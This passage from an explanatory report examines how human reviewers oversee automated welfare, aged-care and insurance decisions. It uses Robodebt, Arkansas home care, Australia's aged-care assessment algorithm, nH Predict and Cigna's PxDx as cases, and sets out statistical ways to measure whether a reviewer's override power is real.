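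The case also shows that a reviewer who checks only the amount of a debt can miss a wrong rule. An earlier tribunal had misread the law on when Chaplin earned his wages, but its method produced a debt of A$806.16, the same figure that the department's reading would have given.

### Wrong code: home care in Arkansas

An institution can adopt a lawful rule and still apply a different one, because someone has to turn the rule into software. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. That year the state switched to a system in which a nurse completed a long questionnaire and an algorithm sorted the person into a category with a fixed number of hours. Many people with severe disabilities lost hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed.

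The software contained mistakes that neither the nurses nor the patients could see. It handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which reduced the hours of care for many people with the condition, and the vendor had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. These faults emerged during litigation, when the claimants' lawyers could question the people who understood the algorithm.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who sued. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants' care. The following year a judge struck down the new system because the state had not given the public proper notice of it, not because of the coding errors. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) includes *Ledgerwood* in a review of 31 American lawsuits and reported harms. The review found that courts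 often stopped state governments' tools fairly quickly, while private companies' tools stayed in use for longer.

Arkansas also shows why it helps to separate error from harsh policy. Some people lost hours because the software misclassified them. Others lost hours because the new categories were less generous than the nurses had been, and correct code would not have helped them. A nurse assessing one patient could see that 32 hours was too few, but she could not tell whether a software error or the policy was the cause.

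### Wrong prediction: the arithmetic of fraud flags

A model can be fairly good at detecting fraud and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit, 2 percent of them fraudulently, and a model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claimants and 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
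| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only about one in four flags (1,600 of 6,500) is correct, because honest claimants are so numerous that even 5 percent of them far outnumber the people committing fraud. A flagged person is still about twelve times as likely to be committing fraud as the average claimant, so the flag is useful for choosing which files to open, but it is wrong too often to justify stopping someone's money.

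When fraud is rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct. If only 0.2 percent of claimants commit fraud, the same model produces 160 correct flags and 4,990 false ones, so about 3 flags in 100 are correct. The Royal Commission heard evidence that fraud in the Australian welfare system was tiny, although ministers had implied otherwise. If 2 percent of claimants commit fraud, an agency that wants half of its flags to be correct needs a model that flags only about 1.6 percent of honest claimants.

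Reviewers can clear many of the 4,900 if they have time to look and the file contains evidence about the suspicious detail. A new bank account, for example, may belong to someone who has just left a violent partner. But a reviewer who hears that the model "catches 80 percent of fraud" may conclude that 80 percent of flagged people are guilty. In Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, agencies treated suspicion as proof and demanded money from thousands of innocent people.

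### Wrong target: cost in place of need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States have used a commercial algorithm to select patients for programmes meant to give extra care to people with the greatest health needs. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, because bills are easy to count and sick people generally have bigger ones.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual illnesses. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for them. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the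 share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This algorithm offered extra help rather than rejecting claims, but the same mistake can cause denials when a home-care model is trained on past hours that were too low. The model's predictions may look very accurate if the agency tests them against the hours that similar people later received. The error appears only when someone measures need another way, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with medical records.

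### What one file can show

Reviewers mostly notice a case because it differs from the others or conflicts with something they know. They can therefore catch an oddity, such as a 30-year-old man whose record gives his age as 103. An error that affects every case is much harder to notice. If a badly weighted question takes four points off everyone's total, the spread of scores still looks normal, and the reviewer's idea of a normal score comes from the same faulty totals.

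| Error | What a single file may show | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A fact that conflicts with another record | A second source, or a call to the claimant |
| Wrong rule | A result that conflicts with the law | A comparison of the rule, the code and the statute |
| Wrong prediction | A circumstance that the model ignored | Knowledge of the person, or later events |
| Wrong target | Usually nothing | Data on the real needs of many people |

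Audits that compare many cases are therefore the main way to find a common error, but in Robodebt, people who looked at single files also saw the fault. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the department, warned her supervisor and an internal help desk that averaging would create debts where none existed. She wrote that staff were having to ignore evidence and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, reached a similar conclusion about the law from individual appeals.

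They could see the error because Taylor could compare the output with evidence of the claimants' real earnings, and the tribunal members could compare it with a statute that referred to income in each fortnight. The argument therefore needs narrowing. A reviewer will rarely find a common error from the model's output and the data behind it alone, but may find one with independent evidence and a clear legal standard. Reviewers can often make that comparison when hand-written rules calculate income. When a learned model predicts cost instead of need, they may have no independent evidence of need to compare with its output.

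### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

More than three years passed between Taylor's warnings and the end of debts based solely on averages. When she wrote, officers were still processing each case by hand, but wrong debts went out anyway. A whistleblower later reported that staff could not check the automated results against evidence that claimants had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, although it had already seen enough of a problem to introduce a manual check.

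Managers also had figures suggesting the whole scheme was faulty. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the same happened at full scale, 60 percent of the planned reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts. But managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so an inaccurate debt counted as a success, at least until someone challenged it.

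Tribunal members had more power than staff because they could set a debt aside. They began to question the legal basis for averaging in 2016, and on 8 March 2017 one of them, Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings that explained why it was unlawful. A minister in the later Labor government, who had a political interest in blaming the previous government, said its members "just pretended the decisions weren't happening" (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The Royal Commission's findings largely support this. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions for the person who had appealed but kept averaging for everyone else.

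The department could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level. An appeal would have made the reasoning public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, but the department did not appeal. The manager of its appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). The volume is a fair point, but a branch of that size could have had a system for flagging rulings that a whole method was unlawful.

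Others who might have stopped the scheme lacked information or did not pursue the issue. The Department of Social Services first gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging, but did not provide the 2014 advice against it. The Ombudsman eventually obtained the earlier advice but accepted a false explanation of the contradiction, and reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018, outside solicitors wrote draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised.

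Even the first case to reach the Federal Court nearly ended as another individual correction. In 2019 government lawyers told the Department of Human Services that averaging could not prove the debt of a claimant named Masterton. The department could have defended its method and got a ruling, but it chose to use other evidence to reduce the debt to nil, hoping the case would end. By then, correcting single cases had become a way to protect averaging from a court ruling, since each claimant who might have forced one no longer owed anything.

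The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which aimed to get such warnings to people who could act on them. It called for making it easier for front-line staff to raise concerns, setting up a system to bring legally significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and publishing first-level rulings that reach important legal conclusions. It also recommended that agencies release the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts could examine the method without waiting for a claimant to appeal.

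## What a reviewer needs in order to override a model

In both Robodebt and the home-care example, having a person between the calculation and the claimant did not help. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her supervisor about Robodebt, could see that averaging created false debts, but she had no power to stop them. The home-care reviewer could have changed the woman's level, but saw only a total of 62 and a proposed level, and so had no reason to change it.

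An override power is meaningful when the reviewer can use it in the cases that call for it, which takes authority, information, skill, time and freedom. Authority means that the law and the institution's rules let the reviewer change the outcome, rather than only add a comment or pass the file up. The reviewer also needs information beyond the score, such as the claimant's answers, medical records or a chance to phone and ask questions. Skill is the ability to reach a defensible view of the case without seeing the score. The reviewer needs enough time to read the material and think about it. And a reviewer is free only if they will not lose pay, a good appraisal or their job over a justified override.

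All five must be present in one person, or in people who talk to each other. Under European guidance on the GDPR, a reviewer should have authority and competence, but a reviewer with both may still sign almost anything if 400 files are due by Friday. Skill can also fade. Nurses in Arkansas had set hours of care on their own judgement before the software was introduced, so they had a basis for thinking that 32 hours was too few. A nurse who joined later and only ever filled in the questionnaire might have had much less to compare it with.

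### Changing a fact the model ignores

One way to test whether a review has any effect is to change a relevant fact that the model doesn't use and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose an agency's form asks whether a woman lives alone but not who helps her, and a note in her file mentions that the neighbour who cooks her dinner is moving away next month. If the reviewer would confirm the model's level 2 rating with or without that note, the review made no difference to her, however long it took.

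Let *s* be the model's score, *z* the relevant facts that the score leaves out, and *d*(*s*, *z*) the final outcome. If *d* stays the same for every realistic change in *z*, the reviewer is only passing on the score. But the outcome should stay the same when an irrelevant fact changes, such as the claimant's surname or the hour at which the file arrived. Without this second requirement, a reviewer who decided by coin toss would appear to respond to the facts. The relevant facts must also be ones that the law allows the reviewer to consider. If the regulations disregard help from neighbours, the reviewer is right not to change the outcome because of it.

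The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a broader account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They propose two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands what the system does and their own responsibility for it.

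The changed-fact test checks tracking for a single reviewer, but tracking is a property of the whole system of people and software, so it can also be achieved without a reviewer. For example, the agency could add a question about the neighbour to the form, and the software would then respond to the answer. Override is most useful for facts that nobody thought to ask about. Tracing is harder to satisfy by redesigning a form, because it requires a responsible person. A reviewer who understands the case but cannot change the outcome is a poor candidate for that role, as is a manager who can change the weights but does not know what they do.

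### How Australia sets a level of home care

Australian aged care assessors interview the people they assess, which puts them in a better position than most reviewers. But since November 2025 they have had no authority to change the level of ongoing home care that an algorithm sets.

Under the Support at Home programme, which began that month, an assessor records the person's answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can raise or lower someone's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs the money, which affects how long they wait.

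Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the tool classifies people in three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their present arrangements meet their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are part of the law, spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third.

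The tool is therefore partly a published set of rules and partly a statistical formula. The national auditor (ANAO) calls it a rules-based algorithm in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. According to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025), the department insists that it is not artificial intelligence. An official argued in the released emails that it was not a "black box", because independent experts could examine it. That may be true of experts to whom the department gives access, but it did little to help an assessor or a family work out why the result was level 3.

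The department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments collected in a three-month trial in 2023. The Hindustan Times article questions what those data can prove. Experts estimated each person's support needs from their answers, but there is no public evidence that anyone then checked whether the resulting services met those needs. This is another case of the wrong target, because an algorithm can reproduce the experts' estimates very well and still fund too little care.

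### How the override narrowed

HelloCare reports that departmental guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. On 31 October, the day before the new system started, the department issued a revised manual that limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use overrides to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

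The override button remained, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told staff that the software would prompt anyone who pressed it for a reason. Officials would also monitor its use as part of managing contracts with the organisations that employ assessors. They promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an assessor might still reasonably hesitate to use the button if doing so could lead to a conversation about their employer's contract.

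In law, a person still makes the decision. An official called an assessment delegate approves the services and sets the classification. But the delegate must follow criteria in the Rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing only the ongoing level that the IAT produces, which would leave the delegate no power to override it.

An outside review of the trial data offers little support for removing the override. The consultancy Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It said a trial period without funding consequences would be prudent, and it gave weight to the possibility that a human would still make the final decision. Its scope did not include whether the system performed well enough to remove that human. It also found gaps in the data, such as low use of the tests of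 memory and thinking in the first half of the trial.

Assessors still choose the answers, prepare the support plan and can approve certain services within the limits the software sets, as Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains. The department let delegates request a correction within 42 days if the assessment contained an error. The government changed the correction process in June 2026, but HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) judged the change inadequate. Correcting an answer helps the woman whose form wrongly recorded "help on some days", but not someone whose level is too low even though all their answers are accurate.

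If assessors control the answers but not the result, an assessor who thinks that level 3 is unsafe can go back and report more difficulty with washing or walking. This would in effect be an override, but no reason would be recorded and the department couldn't count it. Whether assessors do this is unknown, but a rule against open disagreement makes it more tempting, and it would corrupt the data that the department needs to improve the algorithm.

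### The department's case for consistency

The department argues that people with similar needs should get similar funding, and that a common formula achieves this better than thousands of separate judgements. Assessors use clinical judgement in the interview and, where appropriate, in 11 validated tests. When staff asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, the prepared answer was that they could not, but that they should consider culturally appropriate tests.

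There is a serious argument against letting assessors raise a person's level of care. If they can, the amount of care may depend on which assessor visits, or on whether a persuasive relative keeps calling. Money is also limited, so a generous override for one person might mean a longer wait for another. Human discretion has a poor record in other benefit systems, as the SNAP figures showed.

But the formula treats people who give the same answers alike, even if their needs differ. The woman in the home-care case happened to have a good week. Two assessors might also describe the same person differently, and the algorithm would then carry that difference into the funding. A department that wants consistency could test for it by sending two assessors to the same claimants and comparing the resulting funding levels. It could also keep the override and check whether assessors used it unevenly,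 which would be fairly easy because the software requires them to give reasons.

In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament whether the changes amounted to "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She later accused the department of missing the point by blaming assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department is partly right, since assessors do sometimes enter wrong answers. But its position is awkward because it forbids assessors to change the results it blames them for.

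### Review requests and the escalation route

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. More than 200,000 people had assessments in 2024–25, so if assessments continued at that pace, fewer than 1 in 100 asked. This rough comparison is a poor measure of satisfaction, because people often did not know how the tool had reached their level. The number of requests also doesn't show how many succeeded. An internal reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules as the delegate. If so, a review can correct a wrong answer but can't change a bad formula.

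The government has since offered another route, announced in July, that lets assessors refer results they believe are wrong to the department, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Socialmag dates the announcement of a strengthened review route to 16 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a review for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027.

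Escalating disputed cases to a central team has some advantages over letting each assessor decide. The team sees many cases and might notice that the algorithm keeps underrating the needs of, for example, people with early dementia. It could then fix the formula for everyone, which the Robodebt department failed to do when it corrected debts one at a time. But the official who can change the level has only the file, while the assessor has visited the person at home. A test of "exceptional circumstances" may also exclude the ordinary case of someone who needs one level more than the algorithm gave them.

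### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

Australian law gave aged care assessors no authority to replace the automated assessment system's results, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. As complaints about the system grew, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigated. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners backed the inquiry in April and stressed the need for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Anderson's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

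The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people got a wrong one. Anderson's criticism concerns the law, the safeguards and the explanations. It gives substantial reason to let someone correct mistakes, but it does not show that mistakes are common. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite considerable needs. A complaint like this is worth checking, but it cannot show how often the algorithm is wrong.

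The findings also bear on tracing, the requirement that somebody understand the system they are responsible for. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that officials had not understood important parts of the law they had drawn up, and perhaps still did not. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had cited its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones as evidence of careful development. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, which raises doubts about their skill. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) lets non-clinical staff carry out home support assessments but reserves comprehensive ones for clinicians. Knowing who is qualified to do which assessments would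 matter even more if assessors regained the override.

Anderson thought two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission remained unmet. Under the first, agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, tell people how to seek review, and make the underlying algorithms and business rules public. Under the second, the government would give an independent watchdog the job of checking how agencies automate their decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but was unsure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

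His main remedy was a change in the law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The "clinically inappropriate" ground seems workable, but "best interests" is much looser, since nearly everyone would be better off with more care. Parliament would probably need to tie it to assessed need, or else delegates would end up changing the budget case by case.

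### Parliament's response and the government's reply

HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes a bill the opposition introduced in June to restore human override. In November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in an interim report. Senators from several parties criticised the system, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. Labor's senators held back their comments until the final report, which the committee now expects to deliver in November 2027.

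The government has not agreed to a general override. The department "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. Ministers acknowledged that the system's assessments were not always right and announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

Some of the complaints concern rationing more than error. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that the tool, co-payments and other features of the programme also serve to limit spending. An override can do little about such a policy. On 30 June more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help, so approval for a higher level might only have brought a longer wait. But a shortage of money does not fully explain the queue. Centre Alliance MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament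 that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and the minister attributed this to providers' limited capacity to deliver care.

### nH Predict and the freedom to disagree

Reportedly, staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, could depart from a model's prediction, but their managers measured them by how closely they kept to it.

The company's nH Predict tool estimated how long a patient would need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compared the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed the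 target risked discipline or dismissal.

UnitedHealth responded that nH Predict was not used to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients' families have sued over the tool, and the courts have not yet resolved the dispute.

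The reported 1 percent target is very tight. For a predicted stay of 20 days, it allows a difference of less than five hours. Managers might instead have averaged it over each employee's patients, but that would be only slightly more forgiving. For an employee with 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, the allowance would be 10 days for the whole group. If one patient caught an infection and stayed two extra weeks, the employee would be four days over and would have to make up those days from other patients' stays.

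Staff who let patients stay as long as they needed would usually miss such a target, even with an excellent model. In an invented example, the predictions are right on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The average for an employee's 50 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 8/√50, or 1.1 days, and the chance of that average falling within 0.2 days of the prediction would be roughly one in seven. If managers objected only to stays that were too long, the employee would still miss the target about four times in ten by chance. Anyone who regularly met a 1 percent target with a caseload of that size would probably be steering discharges towards it.

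UnitedHealth's answer and STAT's reporting can both be true, because the employees who follow patients' progress may not be the doctors who sign denials. But if those employees recommend when to end a stay, or decide when to send a file to a doctor, pressure on them to meet the target affects which patients are considered for denial. A doctor may be entirely free to decide each case and still see mostly cases that employees sent because of the target.

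Institutions can legitimately compare stays with predictions to find nursing homes that may be keeping patients longer than necessary because each day brings more revenue. But a fairer way to assess staff would be to check whether their departures from the prediction were justified, which a manager can do by reading a sample of files. Rewards can distort judgement as much as punishments do, and they can influence whole companies as well as individual staff. Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, pays its vendors a share of the spending they prevent.

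### PxDx and 1.2 seconds per claim

At the insurer Cigna, the reported problem was too little time for review. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes that Cigna accepts for it. When the codes do not match, a company doctor signs the denial.

In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the refusals took about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

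Cigna said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, used no artificial intelligence, and helped it pay doctors faster for common and relatively inexpensive procedures. It added that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. A refusal to pay is still a denial, though, and may leave the patient with the bill.

If comparing two codes settles the claim, as the reply about simplicity implies, a doctor adds nothing to the comparison, and Cigna should defend its list of accepted codes rather than the doctor's review. The list may be defensible, especially if providers can easily correct a wrong code. But if some claims need medical judgement, a doctor can't identify them in 1.2 seconds. In ProPublica's first example, a man's doctor ordered a vitamin D test because of his persistent bone pain, and Cigna refused the US$350 bill as medically unnecessary.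 His symptoms might have changed the reviewing doctor's mind if that doctor had opened the record.

Real review would cost much more. At three minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 15,000 hours. A full-time doctor works about 340 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 44 of them. It could reasonably decide that this was poor value for low-cost tests and either pay most of the claims or refuse them under an openly automatic rule where the law allows that. Patients have also sued Cigna over PxDx.

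### Measuring the power

Institutions usually describe oversight by saying that a qualified person reviews the case. Several measurements can show how much the review achieves, and none requires access to the model's code.

The most direct way to measure how often a reviewer catches a model's errors is to plant some. An auditor takes closed files whose correct outcome is known, changes an answer in each so that the model gets it wrong, and mixes them with the reviewer's ordinary work. A supervisor removes the planted files before any letter goes out. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 46 to 74 percent. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens.

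The auditor should plant some errors that are visible on the reviewer's screen and others that can be found only with a phone call or a second record. Missing the visible errors suggests that the reviewer lacks the skill, time or freedom to override the model. If the reviewer misses only the hidden ones, the institution probably needs to provide more information. Planted errors may be more clear-cut than real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be more alert than usual, so the measured detection rate will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

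Auditors can also run the changed-fact test by preparing two versions of a file with the same score, one with an extra doctor's letter about a recent fall, and giving each version to different reviewers. If 100 reviewers see each version and the same number confirm the model's outcome, the letter probably had no effect.

An institution can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's score. It can then tell whether they disagreed with the model, whether they gave way, and whether they were right to. Suppose a reviewer does this for 1,000 files and initially disagrees with the model in 120. An expert panel later finds that the reviewer's first judgement was right in 70 of those files and the model was right in 50. The reviewer gave way in 50 of the 70 files where they had been right, and in 40 of the 50 where they had been wrong.

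The final record would contain 30 overrides, 20 of them correct, but would omit the 50 cases in which the reviewer had the right answer and abandoned it. Those cases show that the reviewer had the skill, so the institution should check whether the reviewer lacked authority or freedom, or trusted the score too much. Experiments on how people use a model's advice help to separate these explanations. Having the reviewer judge every file unaided takes time, but a random sample of a few hundred would often be enough.

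Time logs are a cheaper way to check reviews. They can show how long a file was open, which documents the reviewer read and how many cases they signed at once. An average alone can mislead, because a few hour-long reviews can hide hundreds that lasted two seconds, so it is better to report how many reviews were too short for the reviewer to have read the file. Such short times can rule out a serious review, but a long time doesn't prove that one took place, because the reviewer may have done it badly or, knowing that managers count minutes, left the file open while doing something else.

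### What an override rate can show

Institutions often cite how frequently staff override a model. This rate is easy to collect but almost meaningless on its own. When a file has only two possible outcomes, every override either corrects an error or creates one, and the rate counts both the same way.

| Office | Model's errors | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outcomes spoiled | Errors after review |
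|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 180 |

An override rate alone does not show whether reviewers improve a model's decisions. Offices A, B and C all have a rate of 2 percent, but reviewers at A make no mistakes, those at B miss nine in ten of the model's errors, and those at C make a good model's decisions worse. A high rate is just as ambiguous. At D, reviewers are carefully correcting a bad model, while at E their overrides do more harm than good.

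The override rate becomes useful once the model's error rate is known. If *e* is the error rate and *o* the override rate, the share of outcomes still wrong after review is at least |*e* − *o*|. Office B has an error rate of 20 percent and an override rate of 2 percent, so at least 18 percent of its outcomes must still be wrong, even if every override was right. A small difference proves much less, since Office C's two rates are equal and its reviewers still caught none of the model's errors.

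To estimate *e*, the institution has to draw a random sample of files and have qualified people decide them without seeing the model's output. It can't use appeals instead, because people who appeal are not a random sample. It should also measure wrongful approvals and wrongful denials separately, since a reviewer who corrects every wrongful approval but no wrongful denials could still have a respectable override rate.

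The Ombudsman did not establish how often the IAT's results are wrong, so *e* remains unknown for Australian home care. If Parliament restored the override and assessors changed 5 percent of levels, the department and its critics might disagree about whether the algorithm was reliable or the assessors were too timid to overrule it. The independent review could settle much of that disagreement by having clinicians reassess a few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's chosen level.

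## How people use a model's advice

A reviewer who has the authority, information, skill, time and freedom to override a model can still make its decisions worse. Researchers have studied how people use a model's score, some with paid volunteers and others in working offices. Their findings are easier to judge if we know when overturning a denial does less harm than upholding it.

### The cut-off for an override

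Suppose a reviewer has read a file and puts the chance that the denial is wrong at *p*. Let *d* be the harm of a wrongful denial and *a* the harm of a wrongful approval. If the denial stands, the expected harm is *pd*. If the reviewer overturns it, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a*. Overturning is better when

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the same as *p* > *a*/(*a* + *d*).

If a wrongful denial does four times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the cut-off is 20 percent, and the reviewer should overturn any denial more likely than that to be wrong, including many that are probably right. The law often forbids this. Where claimants must prove entitlement on the balance of probabilities, the legal cut-off is 50 percent whatever the harms. But a reviewer who puts the chance of error at 30 percent can still phone the claimant, and the formula is a rough guide to which claimants to call.

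In an invented example, an institution issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 60 percent of the wrong denials and 5 percent of the 800 correct ones. In the last column, a wrongful approval counts as 1 and a wrongful denial as 4.

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Review | 80 | 40 | 360 |
| Overturn everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |

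The reviewer overrides 160 denials, 120 of them correctly. This more than halves the harm, although 80 people are still denied something they qualify for and 40 people get something they don't qualify for.

Now suppose the institution buys a much better model, and only 20 of the 1,000 denials are wrong. The same reviewer overturns 12 of the wrong denials and 49 of the correct ones. The total harm is 81, compared with 80 without any review. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but only 12 of the 61 overrides are now right, just under the 20 percent cut-off. Reviewers therefore need to be more selective about which denials they overturn as a model improves.

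### People with a model against the model alone

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment with 554 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Even those who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor judges of the score's accuracy and their own. The score affected them unevenly, leading to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The workers weren't judges, and Green and Chen called the study a first step.

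A later review found a similar shortfall across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a medium to large effect. But they fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks with a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a claim.

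The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment in the review used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
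| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, a reviewer who would decide badly without the model will probably also be bad at judging when to override it.

Most of those experiments used older, predictive AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, is a review of generative AI that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October, it had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, although only 171 results included a test of the AI alone.

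Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. They also showed larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect of explanations. The experiments differed in many other ways, so these findings don't prove that dividing the task or giving explanations caused the better results. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

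These averages don't show that an insurer can do without reviewers. In the hotel-review test, people and the AI judged the same text, so a person had little to add except judgement. A reviewer of denials may have a doctor's letter that the model never used. The experiments also measured success against answers the researchers already had, so a model built to predict the wrong thing could beat every reviewer on such a test and still refuse the wrong people.

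### Advice that matches what people already think

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Experiments with public officials have found less of it than one might expect, although it is the usual explanation for reviewers who approve every recommendation.

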